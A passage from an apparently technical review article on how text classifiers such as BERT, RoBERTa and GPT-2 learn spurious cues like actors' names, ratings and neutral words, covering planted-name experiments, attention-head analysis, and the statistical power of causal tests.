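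These labels could help despite being unreliable, because every generated sentence got the opposite label regardless of its meaning, so nouns like "horror" still appeared with both labels. The improvement is what one would expect if RoBERTa had relied on such nouns, but the extra variety in the training data could also have caused it.

### Ratings inside the review

A score typed into an IMDB review, such as "8/10", is a case of leakage, meaning that the input reveals the label.

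One of the workers' typical edits was to change such scores. In Kaushik and colleagues' example, a worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" and also changed one adjective. The worker evidently thought the review wouldn't be properly positive with the old score, which supports treating a rating as a genuine cue.

However, a model could use ratings in a way that doesn't generalise. "4/10" is bad and "4/5" is good, so a model that learns only that "4" is bad will make mistakes on websites with a five-star scale. A reviewer may also quote somebody else's score, as in "How does this have 8/10?", which a reader would recognise as a complaint. In both cases, the model would be misinterpreting a genuine cue, much like reading "not terrible" as criticism. Ratings also make IMDB a worse test of language understanding, because a model that looks for "8/10" can classify some reviews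 without understanding anything else in them.

Ratings such as "1/10" can't explain much of the accuracy on IMDB. The ratings that Friedman and colleagues found to be strongly associated with a label appear in at most 915 of the 25,000 training reviews, or 3.7%. Even if BERT could only guess the labels of these reviews without the ratings, its accuracy would fall by less than two points. In practice the fall would be smaller, because reviewers who give a rating usually say other things about the film too. A good test would change only the rating and measure how the output changes, both when the rest of the review agrees with the new rating and when it contradicts it.

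### Searching for neutral words

Rewritten reviews test all the unchanged words at once. Wang and colleagues, who used the example of "Spielberg", tried to find the individual words that BERT uses as shortcuts. Their method has three steps:

1. They measure how much attention BERT's final layer pays to each word when it computes the vector for classification. They multiply this by the probability of the predicted label and average over all the sentences containing the word.
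2. They compare the scores on two datasets. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only for films.
3. They replace each remaining word with synonyms and check whether the model's accuracy changes. This is meant to clear words like "ambitious", which express real praise but mainly occur in film reviews.

They then showed each word to three crowd workers, along with some sentences that contained it, and asked whether the word determines the sentiment. The table shows how many of the top 50 words the workers judged to be shortcuts after each step.

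| Dataset | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Yelp | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 39 | 50 | 50 |

In the first column, the workers judged that 49 of the 50 words with the highest scores from BERT's attention on SST-2 determine the sentiment. The top words include "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". But on kitchen products, they include "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand name "Cuisinart". So this method can give neutral words high scores, but it mostly doesn't on SST-2.

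There are general doubts about whether attention is evidence of reliance, and the published formula has a separate problem. It gives a negative score to words that occur mainly in sentences predicted to be negative, and then takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. The lists therefore presumably include only words associated with positive predictions, and the method would miss a name like Seagal's.

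The third step is closer to a test of reliance because it changes the text. In one example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a product changed the prediction from negative to positive. But the edit also produced the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the bad grammar might have contributed to the change.

On SST-2, the workers thought that two thirds of the final 50 candidate words did determine the sentiment. The confirmed shortcuts included "recycled", "sitcom", "longest", "rises" and "translate". "Recycled" is doubtful, since calling a plot recycled is normally an insult. None of the ten examples that Wang and colleagues print for SST-2 is a person's name.

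If BERT relied heavily on these words, masking them during training should improve its accuracy on other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts in SST-2, retrained the model, and tested it on Amazon reviews. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 87.4% to 87.7% on kitchen products and falling from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics. However, the test isn't very sensitive, because words like "sitcom" rarely appear in product reviews. Testing the model on negative film reviews that contain the supposedly positive shortcuts would have been more revealing.

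### Neutral words that move towards sentiment words

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined how fine-tuning changes a model's internal vectors. They gave RoBERTa one word at a time, recorded the resulting vector, and found the word's nearest neighbours, the words whose vectors point in the most similar directions. Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "rosenberg" and "goldberg". Afterwards they included "exquisite", "lasting" and "remarkable".

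Their spurious score measures this movement:

score = (1/K) Σ |f(nᵢ) − f(mᵢ)|

Here n₁ to n_K are the word's K = 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning, m₁ to m_K are its K nearest neighbours afterwards, and f is the probability a reference classifier gives that a neighbour is positive. A word scores high if fine-tuning replaces its neutral neighbours with words of praise or criticism.

To check the score, Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with "movie" was negative and every one with "book" was positive. "Movie" then scored 67.4 points, compared with 0.09 when they trained on a random selection. "Film", which they had not manipulated, scored 0.03 in both cases.

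Chew and colleagues propose to prevent the movement by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original one. One version adds the square of each parameter's change to the training objective as a penalty. Another freezes the model and trains only the classification layer and a short set of additional input vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning on the selected Amazon reviews gave 53.3% accuracy on a random sample of reviews containing "movie" or "book". The penalty raised this to 91.3% and the additional vectors to 92.9%, close to the 95.6% from training on a random selection. These gains are large, but the association in the selected reviews was far stronger than any that occurs naturally in film reviews. Chew and colleagues report no such gain for SST-2.

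Chew and colleagues' result for "spielberg" is real, but it doesn't show how much the name affects predictions. In SST-2, 92% of the training texts that contain the name are positive, but many of these texts are phrases from the same sentence, so the figure may rest on only a few sentences. More importantly, the vector represents the name by itself, and leaning positive is a reasonable default when there is no other context. The name might still have almost no influence on the prediction for a sentence that also contains "terrible". Their paper opens with a similar but hypothetical example, in which a model learns from phrases like "stunning performances" that "performances" is positive and then misreads "lackluster performances". They don't report such an error from a model trained on SST-2.

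They also used the score to search for shortcuts in SST-2. Human annotators agreed that 53% of the top 50 words were spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. The confirmed words include "allow", "default", "sleeps", "bottom" and "not". These percentages depend heavily on how "spurious" is defined, since a good model has to use "not", and "bottom" can also express a judgement, as in "the bottom of the barrel". Names and genres are not prominent in either search's list of SST-2 shortcuts.

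### How large the effects are

These studies measure different things, but several report accuracy on the crowd workers' rewritten reviews for models trained with and without such reviews. Comparing those two accuracies is better than comparing accuracy on original and rewritten reviews, because the rewritten ones are easier in some ways. BERT trained on both kinds classifies 95.1% of the rewritten reviews correctly and 88.5% of the originals. The first three rows come from Kaushik and colleagues, the fourth from Schmaltz and the last from Howard and colleagues.

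| Model | Trained on originals only | Rewritten reviews included | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 54.3 | 87.3 | 33.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 59.6 | 92.0 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 86.1 | 95.1 | 9.0 |
| Larger BERT, kept fixed | 88.7 | 96.5 | 7.8 |
| RoBERTa | 92.1 | 97.3 | 5.3 |

In the first four rows, the amount of training data is the same with and without rewritten reviews. RoBERTa was trained on about twice as much data when they were included, so its difference may be slightly too large.

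Pretraining on general text evidently reduces the problem a great deal. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits from pretraining on text in which the spurious patterns don't hold. BERT also learns the meaning of rare sentiment words and of phrases like "supposed to be" during pretraining, which would help by increasing the effect of the words that workers inserted.

The differences include everything that makes rewritten reviews hard for a model trained only on originals: neutral words, sentiment words left over from the original, too little weight on the new sentiment words, and unfamiliar phrasing. In Wang and Culotta's logistic regression, neutral words accounted for about 28% of the change in weights that corrected long reviews. If a similar share applied to BERT and RoBERTa, which is only a guess, neutral words would explain one to three points of accuracy. They could still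 change the predicted probabilities for many other reviews without changing the predicted labels.

This test is too small to tell us much about reliance on names. The actors and directors that Friedman and colleagues found to be strongly associated with a label appear in at most 925 of the 25,000 training reviews. At that rate, about 18 of the 488 test reviews would mention one of them. If BERT misclassified a third of those because of the name, its accuracy would fall by little more than one percentage point.

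## What decides whether a correlation in the data is learned

The crowd workers' test reviews mention too few actors to show how much a model relies on actors' names. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a correlation in the training data, which also lets them choose its strength. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in IMDB reviews and varied how often the names appeared and how consistently they occurred with one label.

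### Planted actor names

Eshuijs and colleagues cut each review down to two sentences, around an actor's name if the review contained one. They arbitrarily picked a "Good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, and a "Bad" actor, such as Adam Sandler. They replaced the original actor with the Good one in a few positive training reviews and with the Bad one in a few negative training reviews, always substituting men for men and women for women. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the modified training set and tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor.

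The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly when the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, averaged over four pairs of actors. (The paper once gives this frequency as 0.03%, but it also gives the number as 72 reviews, which is 0.3%.)

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

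Putting the Good actor into a negative review lowers accuracy from 70% to 33%, so the model classifies two thirds of these reviews as positive. Averaged over both labels, the misleading actor lowers accuracy by 33 points.

The effect depends heavily on frequency. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on negative reviews when the Good actor replaced the original. A minus sign means accuracy rose. Each entry comes from a single trained model.

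| Frequency | Planted reviews (approx.) | Freeman | Streep | Hanks | Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.03% | 7 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 24 | 51 | 41 | 30 |
| 1% | 250 | 82 | 68 | 70 | 73 |

At 1%, the model relied almost entirely on the name and correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews with the Good actor. At 0.1%, two of the names had a clear effect and two had practically none. The difference could be due to the names themselves or to chance in training, and one model per name isn't enough to tell which.

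Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the cue's precision, which they call purity, at a frequency of 0.1%. At 80% purity, about 19 reviews containing the cue had the associated label and 5 had the other. The misleading actor still lowered accuracy by 4 points. At full purity, the Good actors lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 8 points.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) used the same dataset with planted names at higher frequencies. One part of its training data had a purity of 100% and another 85%. With ordinary training, a misleading actor's name lowered performance by 16 points when 10% of the reviews contained a planted name and by 29 points when 25% did. The direction agrees with Eshuijs and colleagues' result, but both drops are far smaller than the one they found at a frequency of 1%. The exceptions in the 85% part may explain some of the gap, and differences in training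 may explain the rest. Either way, there is no fixed frequency at which a model starts to rely on a name.

### How the name reaches the output

Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's. To find the heads that carry the effect of a name, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on positive reviews containing the Bad actor's name, and again with a random name of the same length. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second run. If this moved the final logit back towards positive, the component must have carried part of the name's effect.

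The largest effect came from one attention head in the last layer, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before. The main head attends more to the planted name than to a random name, and the information it copies from the name to the end of the text favours the planted label. Most of that information originates in the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each token separately. In effect, the model looks up the name in the first layer and adds the result to its prediction in the last layers.

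This route accounts for more than half of the effect. Replacing a random name with the Bad actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. When Eshuijs and colleagues kept the random name and transferred only the signals along this route, accuracy fell by 11 points. On negative reviews, the Bad actor raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and transferring only these signals raised it by 11.4.

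They also switched the heads off, after which the misleading actor lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with the original actor changed by less than a point. Accuracy on negative reviews that named the Good actor rose from 32% to 62%, but was still 11 points lower than with the original name.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides prematurely, before it has processed the whole review. This is a slightly odd way to distinguish shortcuts from proper reading, because GPT-2 works from left to right. The vector for any word, including "terrible", contains information only about that word and the words before it. When they used such attention heads to score the words of unaltered reviews, sentiment words were among the top-scoring words as often as they were with LIME. The heads may therefore process words that favour one label in general,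 and have come to process the planted names in the same way during training. If so, it is surprising that switching them off reduced ordinary accuracy so little, though Eshuijs and colleagues note that other heads can compensate.

The analysis works less well for weak cues. When the planted names were rare, their effect was spread over more components, and the most important head no longer distinguished them from random names. Someone using this analysis could easily miss a classifier's reliance on a name that was not planted.

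### Competition from other words

It may seem strange that 72 reviews out of nearly 25,000 can matter so much. The bag-of-words logistic regression helps to explain it. At each step of training, the weight of a word changes in proportion to

average of (y − p) × x

Here y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, p is the model's current probability that the review is positive, and x is the number of times the word occurs. Reviews without "Freeman" have x = 0, so only reviews that mention him affect the weight of his name. A positive review that mentions him once pushes the weight up by 0.5 if p is 0.5, but by only 0.02 if the other words have already raised p to 0.98. Negative reviews that mention him push the weight down.

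The upward and downward pushes on the weight of his name cancel when the reviews that mention him once have an average predicted probability of being positive equal to the share of them that are positive. Suppose 80% of them are positive and the other words already give them an average probability of 0.8. His name then needs no weight, even though it is clearly associated with the label. But if all of them are positive, no review pushes the weight down, and it keeps growing, more and more slowly, until training stops.

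A word's frequency affects how fast its weight grows, and its purity, meaning how consistently it appears with one label, affects where the weight stops. The other words determine how much is left for that word to explain. This is exact only for logistic regression. A neural network is less predictable because it can also change what its vectors represent, but experiments mostly show the same pattern.

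Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, tested how much BERT learns from stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". BERT trained on IMDB reviews reduced to their stop words in random order classified 68.7% of such reviews correctly. BERT trained on full reviews classified only 57.7% of these scrambled reviews correctly. The association between stop words and labels was the same in both cases, but the second model had better cues to learn from. It learned less than half as much from the stop words, measured by accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the difference could come from the second model's unfamiliarity with scrambled input, and the usual list of stop words isn't entirely neutral because it includes "not" and "no".

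Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, did the reverse and made the other words progressively less useful. They selected about 6,000 IMDB reviews that contained adjectives from only one of two lists, either positive ("good", "great", "wonderful", "excellent" and "best") or negative ("bad", "terrible", "awful", "poor" and "negative"). The label agreed with the adjective in 67% of these reviews. They raised this share to 75%, 84%, 92% and finally 100% by changing the labels of more and more of the remaining reviews, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on each set.

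The more labels agreed with the adjectives, the less accurate the model was on validation reviews, where the rule didn't hold to the same extent. But the added labels were false, and false labels can lower accuracy without teaching a model any rule. Activity inside the network helps separate these explanations. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues shuffled many of the labels at random, which forces a network to memorise individual reviews, and each neuron's activity varied more across reviews. Relabelling by adjective made it vary less, especially when every label followed the rule, so DistilBERT seems to have learned the simple rule.

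This experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary models rely too much on "good". With the original labels, a model that used only the listed adjectives would get a third of these reviews wrong, so it could greatly reduce its training error by using the rest of the text. When the adjectives match the label 100% of the time, using the rest of the text can't reduce that error any further.

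### Ease of extraction

Two cues can be equally common and predict the label equally well, yet one may be much easier for a model to detect. Zhou, Tang and colleagues compared several kinds of planted cue in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), using one- to five-star Yelp reviews and short texts labelled with one of four emotions. In the simplest case, they inserted "honestly" into every five-star review, three quarters of the four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. They then tested BERT on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed.

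| Planted cue | Yelp: same / reversed | Emotions: same / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | 63.4 / 36.4 | 91.4 / 20.3 |
| Any of 15 phrases with that meaning | 63.5 / 44.8 | 91.0 / 50.2 |
| A country rather than a city | 65.0 / 38.1 | 91.5 / 33.7 |
| Formal rather than casual style | 60.8 / 41.5 | 89.1 / 30.2 |
| Shakespeare's rather than Hemingway's style | 60.4 / 33.3 | 73.7 / 18.7 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the association is equally strong in both. Spreading the association over fifteen phrases reduced the loss from 27 to 19 points on Yelp and from 71 to 41 on emotions. Each phrase is then rarer, and BERT has to learn that they belong together. But a cue doesn't have to be a particular word. None of the countries and cities in the test texts appeared in the planted training sentences, so BERT must have learned something about countries in general.

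Weakening the association reduced the effect further. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied all the insertion probabilities by 0.8, the average contribution of "honestly" to the five-star logit, as measured by the attribution method SHAP, fell from 1.58 to 0.53. The word still never occurred in a one-star review, so it remained informative, but many five-star reviews now lacked it and the model had to recognise them in other ways.

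*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Its tests include a dash at the start of the text, which is trivial to detect, and an even number of spaces among the first 11 tokens, which is practically impossible to detect.

Writing style is present in nearly every word, which gives a model many chances to detect it. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite SST-2 sentences as Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare while keeping their sentiment. In the version with the strongest correlation, 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. BERT then classified only about 27% of sentences correctly in the worst of the four combinations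 of label and style.

The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 90%. That figure can't come from the test set it describes, in which styles are assigned at random, because 27% accuracy on a quarter of the sentences would limit the total to 82%. It presumably comes from sentences that keep the training association, where the style helps.

GPT-2 did even worse, scoring close to zero in its worst combination. Kasa and colleagues used it as a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and picks the label that makes it more probable. That estimate depends on every word, so a Shakespearean "doth" counts against "positive" whether or not it has anything to do with sentiment. BERT is trained only to separate the labels, so it can ignore words that don't help. The two models differ in other ways too, and Kasa and colleagues trained each with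 a single random seed. Still, the generative method also did worse in their experiments on artificial data, where the two networks were almost the same size.

A prompt can also affect what a model learns from a correlation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and the others always had low ones. This lowered the model's accuracy when the correlation was reversed. Including an instruction to rely on ambiance in the training prompts prevented most of this loss. One plausible reason is that the instruction already made the model use the cue, so training had less to change.

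### Pretraining and chance

Pretraining helped models with the crowd workers' rewritten reviews, and it also seems to reduce reliance on stop words. In the experiment by Liusie and colleagues, a network with BERT's design but no pretraining reached 88.2% accuracy on full IMDB reviews, compared with 94.2% for BERT. On the scrambled stop words alone, it reached 60.0%, compared with 57.7% for BERT. The gap in stop-word accuracy was wider on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, at 57.3% compared with 53.7% for BERT.

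*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of robustness. A model that has learned to predict a hidden word from its context can often get the same information from the context as from the word itself, so it relies less on the word when it learns the label. The argument requires the context to predict the word well, which may be true of "thrilling" but is less likely for an actor's name inserted at random.

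Pretraining can also make a cue easier to use, as the result for unseen countries suggests. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the association between "honestly" and the label on Yelp, F1 fell by 0.31 for BERT, 0.04 for Llama 2 7B and 0.56 for Llama 2 13B. The 13B model had also scored highest on the test with the original association, so it was probably better at using the cue.

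What a model learns also depends on chance, because a random seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples. Even with names unaltered, the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained ranged from 60% to 87% accuracy on negative reviews. If a model already leans positive, even a small effect from "Freeman" can make it misclassify a negative review. A result from one seed may therefore not hold for another model trained on the same data.

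### Many weak associations

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) studied what happens when thousands of words each have a slight association with a label, which planting one cue at a time can't show. They used tasks that involve pairs of texts, such as recognising duplicate questions, because hardly any single word should reveal the answer, unlike in sentiment classification.

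They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and compared a model's accuracy when an example containing one of these words had the word's usual label and when it had a different one. RoBERTa was more accurate on examples with the usual label in two of the three datasets. In the third, QNLI, the evidence for a difference varied with the random seed, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.053.

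Next they reweighted the training examples so that several thousand words were more evenly distributed across the labels. In the dataset of duplicate questions, the average imbalance fell from 0.154 to 0.047. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted examples showed weaker evidence of bias, but the evidence remained very strong in the same two datasets. Networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed evidence of bias in all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only source.

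One reason may be that balancing single words made pairs of adjacent words less balanced. In SNLI, the pairs' average imbalance roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. This resembles Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy example, in which "very good" remains a shortcut after every single word has been balanced. Another possible reason is that the examples with unusual labels are harder, or sometimes mislabelled. The p-values don't show how large the bias is, because they depend on the number of test examples.

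Testing one word at a time can miss a sentiment classifier's reliance on neutral words. If twenty neutral words each add 0.05 to the logit, removing any one of them barely changes the output, but together they add 1, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data makes a model indifferent to irrelevant words like "Spielberg", but not to words that the label depends on, such as negations.

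### From planted names to ordinary reviews

The planted names show that a pretrained model can learn to rely on an actor's name from a few dozen reviews, but not that ordinary IMDB models do so to the same extent, because most natural conditions are less favourable. The names that Friedman and colleagues found in positive reviews were 88.6% positive as a group, so some reviews contradict the association. Their negative names appeared in 174 reviews altogether, and each name appeared in far fewer. That is closer to the planted frequency of 0.1%, where the effect ranged from none to 16 points even when every review containing the name had the same label.

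The two-sentence reviews probably exaggerate the effect too. GPT-2 classified only 77% of them correctly with the original names, so the other words often didn't make the label clear, in training or at test time. Full IMDB reviews contain more sentiment words, and BERT classifies over 90% of them correctly. Natural names have one advantage over planted ones, since they come with other cues, such as characters and genres, that may favour the same label. The small shifts that Ravuru and Srivastava found for common sentiment words suggest that high frequency isn't sufficient either.

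The best evidence on natural names in this experiment comes from the models trained with only two to seven planted reviews. In these models, adding Freeman, Streep or Hanks to negative reviews changed accuracy by about two points at most. Adding Cate Blanchett's name lowered it by 6 and 7 points in two separately trained models, and raised accuracy on positive reviews by 3 and 7 points. So few planted reviews are very unlikely to have caused this by themselves, since 24 had no visible effect for Streep or Hanks. GPT-2 may have learned to associate Blanchett with praise from the unaltered IMDB reviews or from its pretraining. If so, natural reliance on a name occurs, but it varies between actors and is much weaker than the effect of 72 consistent planted reviews.

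## Why a causal test can find no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o write the edits that removed sentiment words from reviews without changing the verdict. They would have counted a pattern as exploited if the probability of its associated label fell by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. None of the eight patterns they tested on IMDB or the five on SST-2 met these conditions. Their conclusion that BERT ignores these patterns depends on four premises:

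1. The edit removed the evidence that the word provided, not only the word.
2. If a model uses a word, removing it changes the output noticeably.
3. The experiment included enough texts to detect such a change.
4. The model received the part of the text that changed.

The first two are probably false for many of these reviews, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. The other two are harder to check but less likely to explain the result.

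### Edits that keep the verdict

To remove "terrible" from "The acting is terrible" and keep the sentence negative, an editor must express the criticism another way, perhaps as "The acting ruins every scene". A competent reader would call both versions negative, so a good classifier's output should hardly change.

A bag-of-words model could produce the same result. Suppose it gives "terrible" a weight of −2.5, "ruins" a weight of −2.3 and every other word zero. When "ruins" replaces "terrible", the probability of a negative label falls from 0.92 to 0.91, well within the 3-point threshold. The model only adds up the weights of sentiment words, yet the test would find no reliance on "terrible".

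GPT-4o's instructions ruled out replacing a word with a near-synonym. But the edited text must keep the original verdict, so no instruction can remove the verdict from it. Ravuru and Srivastava's example edit comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In the original sentence, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". UNMASK counts this as removing the negation because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation could still use both new words.

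The requirement to keep the verdict also affects which texts end up in the test. A text whose verdict depends on a single word is the hardest to edit without changing the verdict. GPT-4o had a limited number of attempts, and a text was dropped if they all failed. The accepted pairs therefore probably include too many texts that express their verdict more than once.

Edits that accidentally changed the correct label can't explain why the test found no effect, because they would normally make the shifts larger. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments (a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity), and found that 94 kept the correct label. None were movie reviews, so the rate for those is unknown.

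This first problem best explains the result on SST-2. In sentences of 19 tokens, removing the sentiment word often leaves little else to indicate the verdict, so the editor has to supply a substitute.

### Several words for one verdict

IMDB reviews are long enough that an edit may not need to add anything. Suppose a negative review contains five sentiment words, and a model adds 1 to the negative label's logit for each.

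| Words removed | Logit | Probability of the label | Total shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | −11.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.731 | −26.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | −49.3 |

The model uses all five words equally, but if they are deleted one at a time, the first deletion shifts the probability by only 1.1 points and the last shifts it by 23. To pass the 3-point threshold alone, a word would have to contribute more than a third of the total logit. In a short sentence whose only sentiment word contributes 2 to the logit, deleting that word lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50.

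Part of the problem is saturation, where a large change in the logit barely changes the probability because the probability is already close to 0 or 1. Measuring the change in the logit would solve this part, but Ravuru and Srivastava report only probabilities. Their mean shift on IMDB was 0.67 percentage points. If the label's probability started at 0.99, a drop of that size would cut its odds by 40%, from 99 to about 59. If it started at 0.95, the odds would fall by only 12%. A high starting point is plausible, since Pham and colleagues found that similar models had a mean confidence of 0.99 on the SST-2 sentences they classified correctly.

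Even a test that measures logits can find no effect if the model treats two words as interchangeable. For example, a model might use only the strongest sentiment word in each review. If a review contains "terrible" and "awful", and the two are equally strong, removing either one alone doesn't change the logit, but removing both could change it a lot.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it makes standard tests on neural networks systematically miss causes. These tests follow the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. Lewis later noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller writes about the internal parts of a network, such as neurons, but the argument applies equally to words, so "terrible"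 can be one cause of a prediction that would have been the same without it.

### What the sample could rule out

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published experiments on language processing and concluded that many have too little power. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, notes that researchers in the field rarely calculate power, although doing so is good or standard practice in psychology and clinical trials.

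One of Ravuru and Srivastava's results on MNLI shows how a causal test can lack the power to detect an effect. They tested a pattern in which one sentence contains a word like "always" and the other contains a word like "never". Removing the pattern shifted BERT's output by −7.4 points on average, a larger shift than for two of the patterns they confirmed as exploited (−6.8 and −6.7). But they had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts, and the p-value was 0.11. They estimated the power at 0.34, which is the figure for a 5% significance level. At the 1% level in their list of settings, it would be about 0.15.

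They think BERT may really not use this pattern, partly because the effect was small. Its Cohen's d (the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) was 0.32. But the pattern for negation words had an even smaller d, 0.28, and it passed the test easily because it had 421 pairs.

For the sentiment patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava give neither the number of pairs nor confidence intervals, and they trained only one model per dataset. If they drew the texts from the same sample of 5,000 that they used to find the patterns, as they did for MNLI, each SST-2 pattern would have supplied about 17 to 88 texts, and any failed edits would have reduced that number. They left out five of the ten SST-2 patterns because too few texts contained them. If these were the five rarest, the test covered only words of praise, with "great" in three of the five remaining patterns, and did not measure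 the effect of "awful" or "terrible".

#### Testing for the absence of an effect

A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest effect that would still be negligible. The data rule out a larger effect in either direction if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin.

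With a margin of 3 points, the number of pairs needed depends on how much the shifts vary between texts. If the true mean shift is −0.67 points, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 30 pairs when the standard deviation is 5 points, 115 when it is 10, and 710 when it is 25. The published statistics for MNLI imply standard deviations of roughly 17 to 40 points. The variation on IMDB is probably smaller, because outputs close to 0 or 1 have less room to move.

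Some indirect evidence suggests that the IMDB estimates were fairly precise. If each pattern's mean shift had a standard error of 3 points, chance alone would put it about 2.4 points from zero on average. The eight means were on average only 0.67 points from zero. An average effect above 3 points is therefore unlikely for most of the IMDB patterns, and low power is probably not the main reason for the null result.

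The same figures suggest a small real effect. Ravuru and Srivastava report a mean shift of −0.67 points and a mean absolute shift of 0.67 points. These can match only if all eight shifts were negative, as expected if BERT uses the words. The two figures for SST-2 also match, at 0.26. If the patterns were independent and had no effect, the chance that all eight shifts would be negative is 1 in 256, and for the five on SST-2 it is 1 in 32. The true chances are higher because the patterns share words and reviews, and Ravuru and Srivastava may have used the two measures loosely. Still, a single test on all the patterns together might have detected an effect that thirteen separate tests missed.

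Averaging over reviews can also obscure large shifts that occur in only a few of them. Suppose removing "terrible" lowers the probability by 50 points in 2% of reviews and has no effect in the rest. A sample of 30 reviews would have a 55% chance of containing no affected reviews. Such a sample would show no shift and almost no variation, so its confidence interval would be narrow and wrong. As a rough rule, if a researcher sees no large shifts in n pairs, up to 3/n of all reviews could still have one. That is 10% for 30 pairs and 1% for 300.

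### Text that the model never received

BERT can process at most 512 tokens, and researchers often set a lower limit to save time. Text beyond the limit is cut off, so editing it can't affect the output. Ravuru and Srivastava report a limit of 128 tokens for their MNLI models but don't report one for their sentiment models.

If the 128-token limit also applied to IMDB, where the mean length is 231, the model would have received no more than about 55% of the text. Edits to the rest would have had no effect and would have diluted the average, but not by enough to explain the null result. If 55% of the edits fell within the limit, their average shift would have been about 1.2 points instead of 0.67, still below the threshold. On SST-2, hardly any sentences would reach the limit.

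### Derogatory words as a counterexample

Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected no effect because sentiment words are what the task measures, whereas negation in MNLI is logically independent of the answer. This argument is puzzling because it would make sentiment words genuine cues, which a good model ought to use.

Their results on CivilComments also contradict it. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the probability of a toxic label by 66.8 points for BERT and 65.6 for RoBERTa, the largest effect of any pattern tested on that dataset. Insults are surely a genuine cue for toxicity. "Stupid" also appears in two of the IMDB patterns that had no detectable effect. Negation in MNLI is another counterexample. Joshi and colleagues classify it as necessary for the correct label, and removing it shifted BERT's output by −7.9 points.

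The difference more likely comes from how much other evidence the edits left in the text. A comment can be toxic because of a single insult, and removing that insult may leave it non-toxic. The human reviewer found that 49 of the 50 CivilComments edits had kept the correct label, but only five of the 50 were for derogatory words. If comments usually stayed toxic without the insult, BERT's average probability of at most 0.33 for the toxic label after the edits would be strong evidence that it relied too heavily on insults. If they usually didn't, BERT was right to change its predictions by a large amount.

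### Could BERT really ignore sentiment words?

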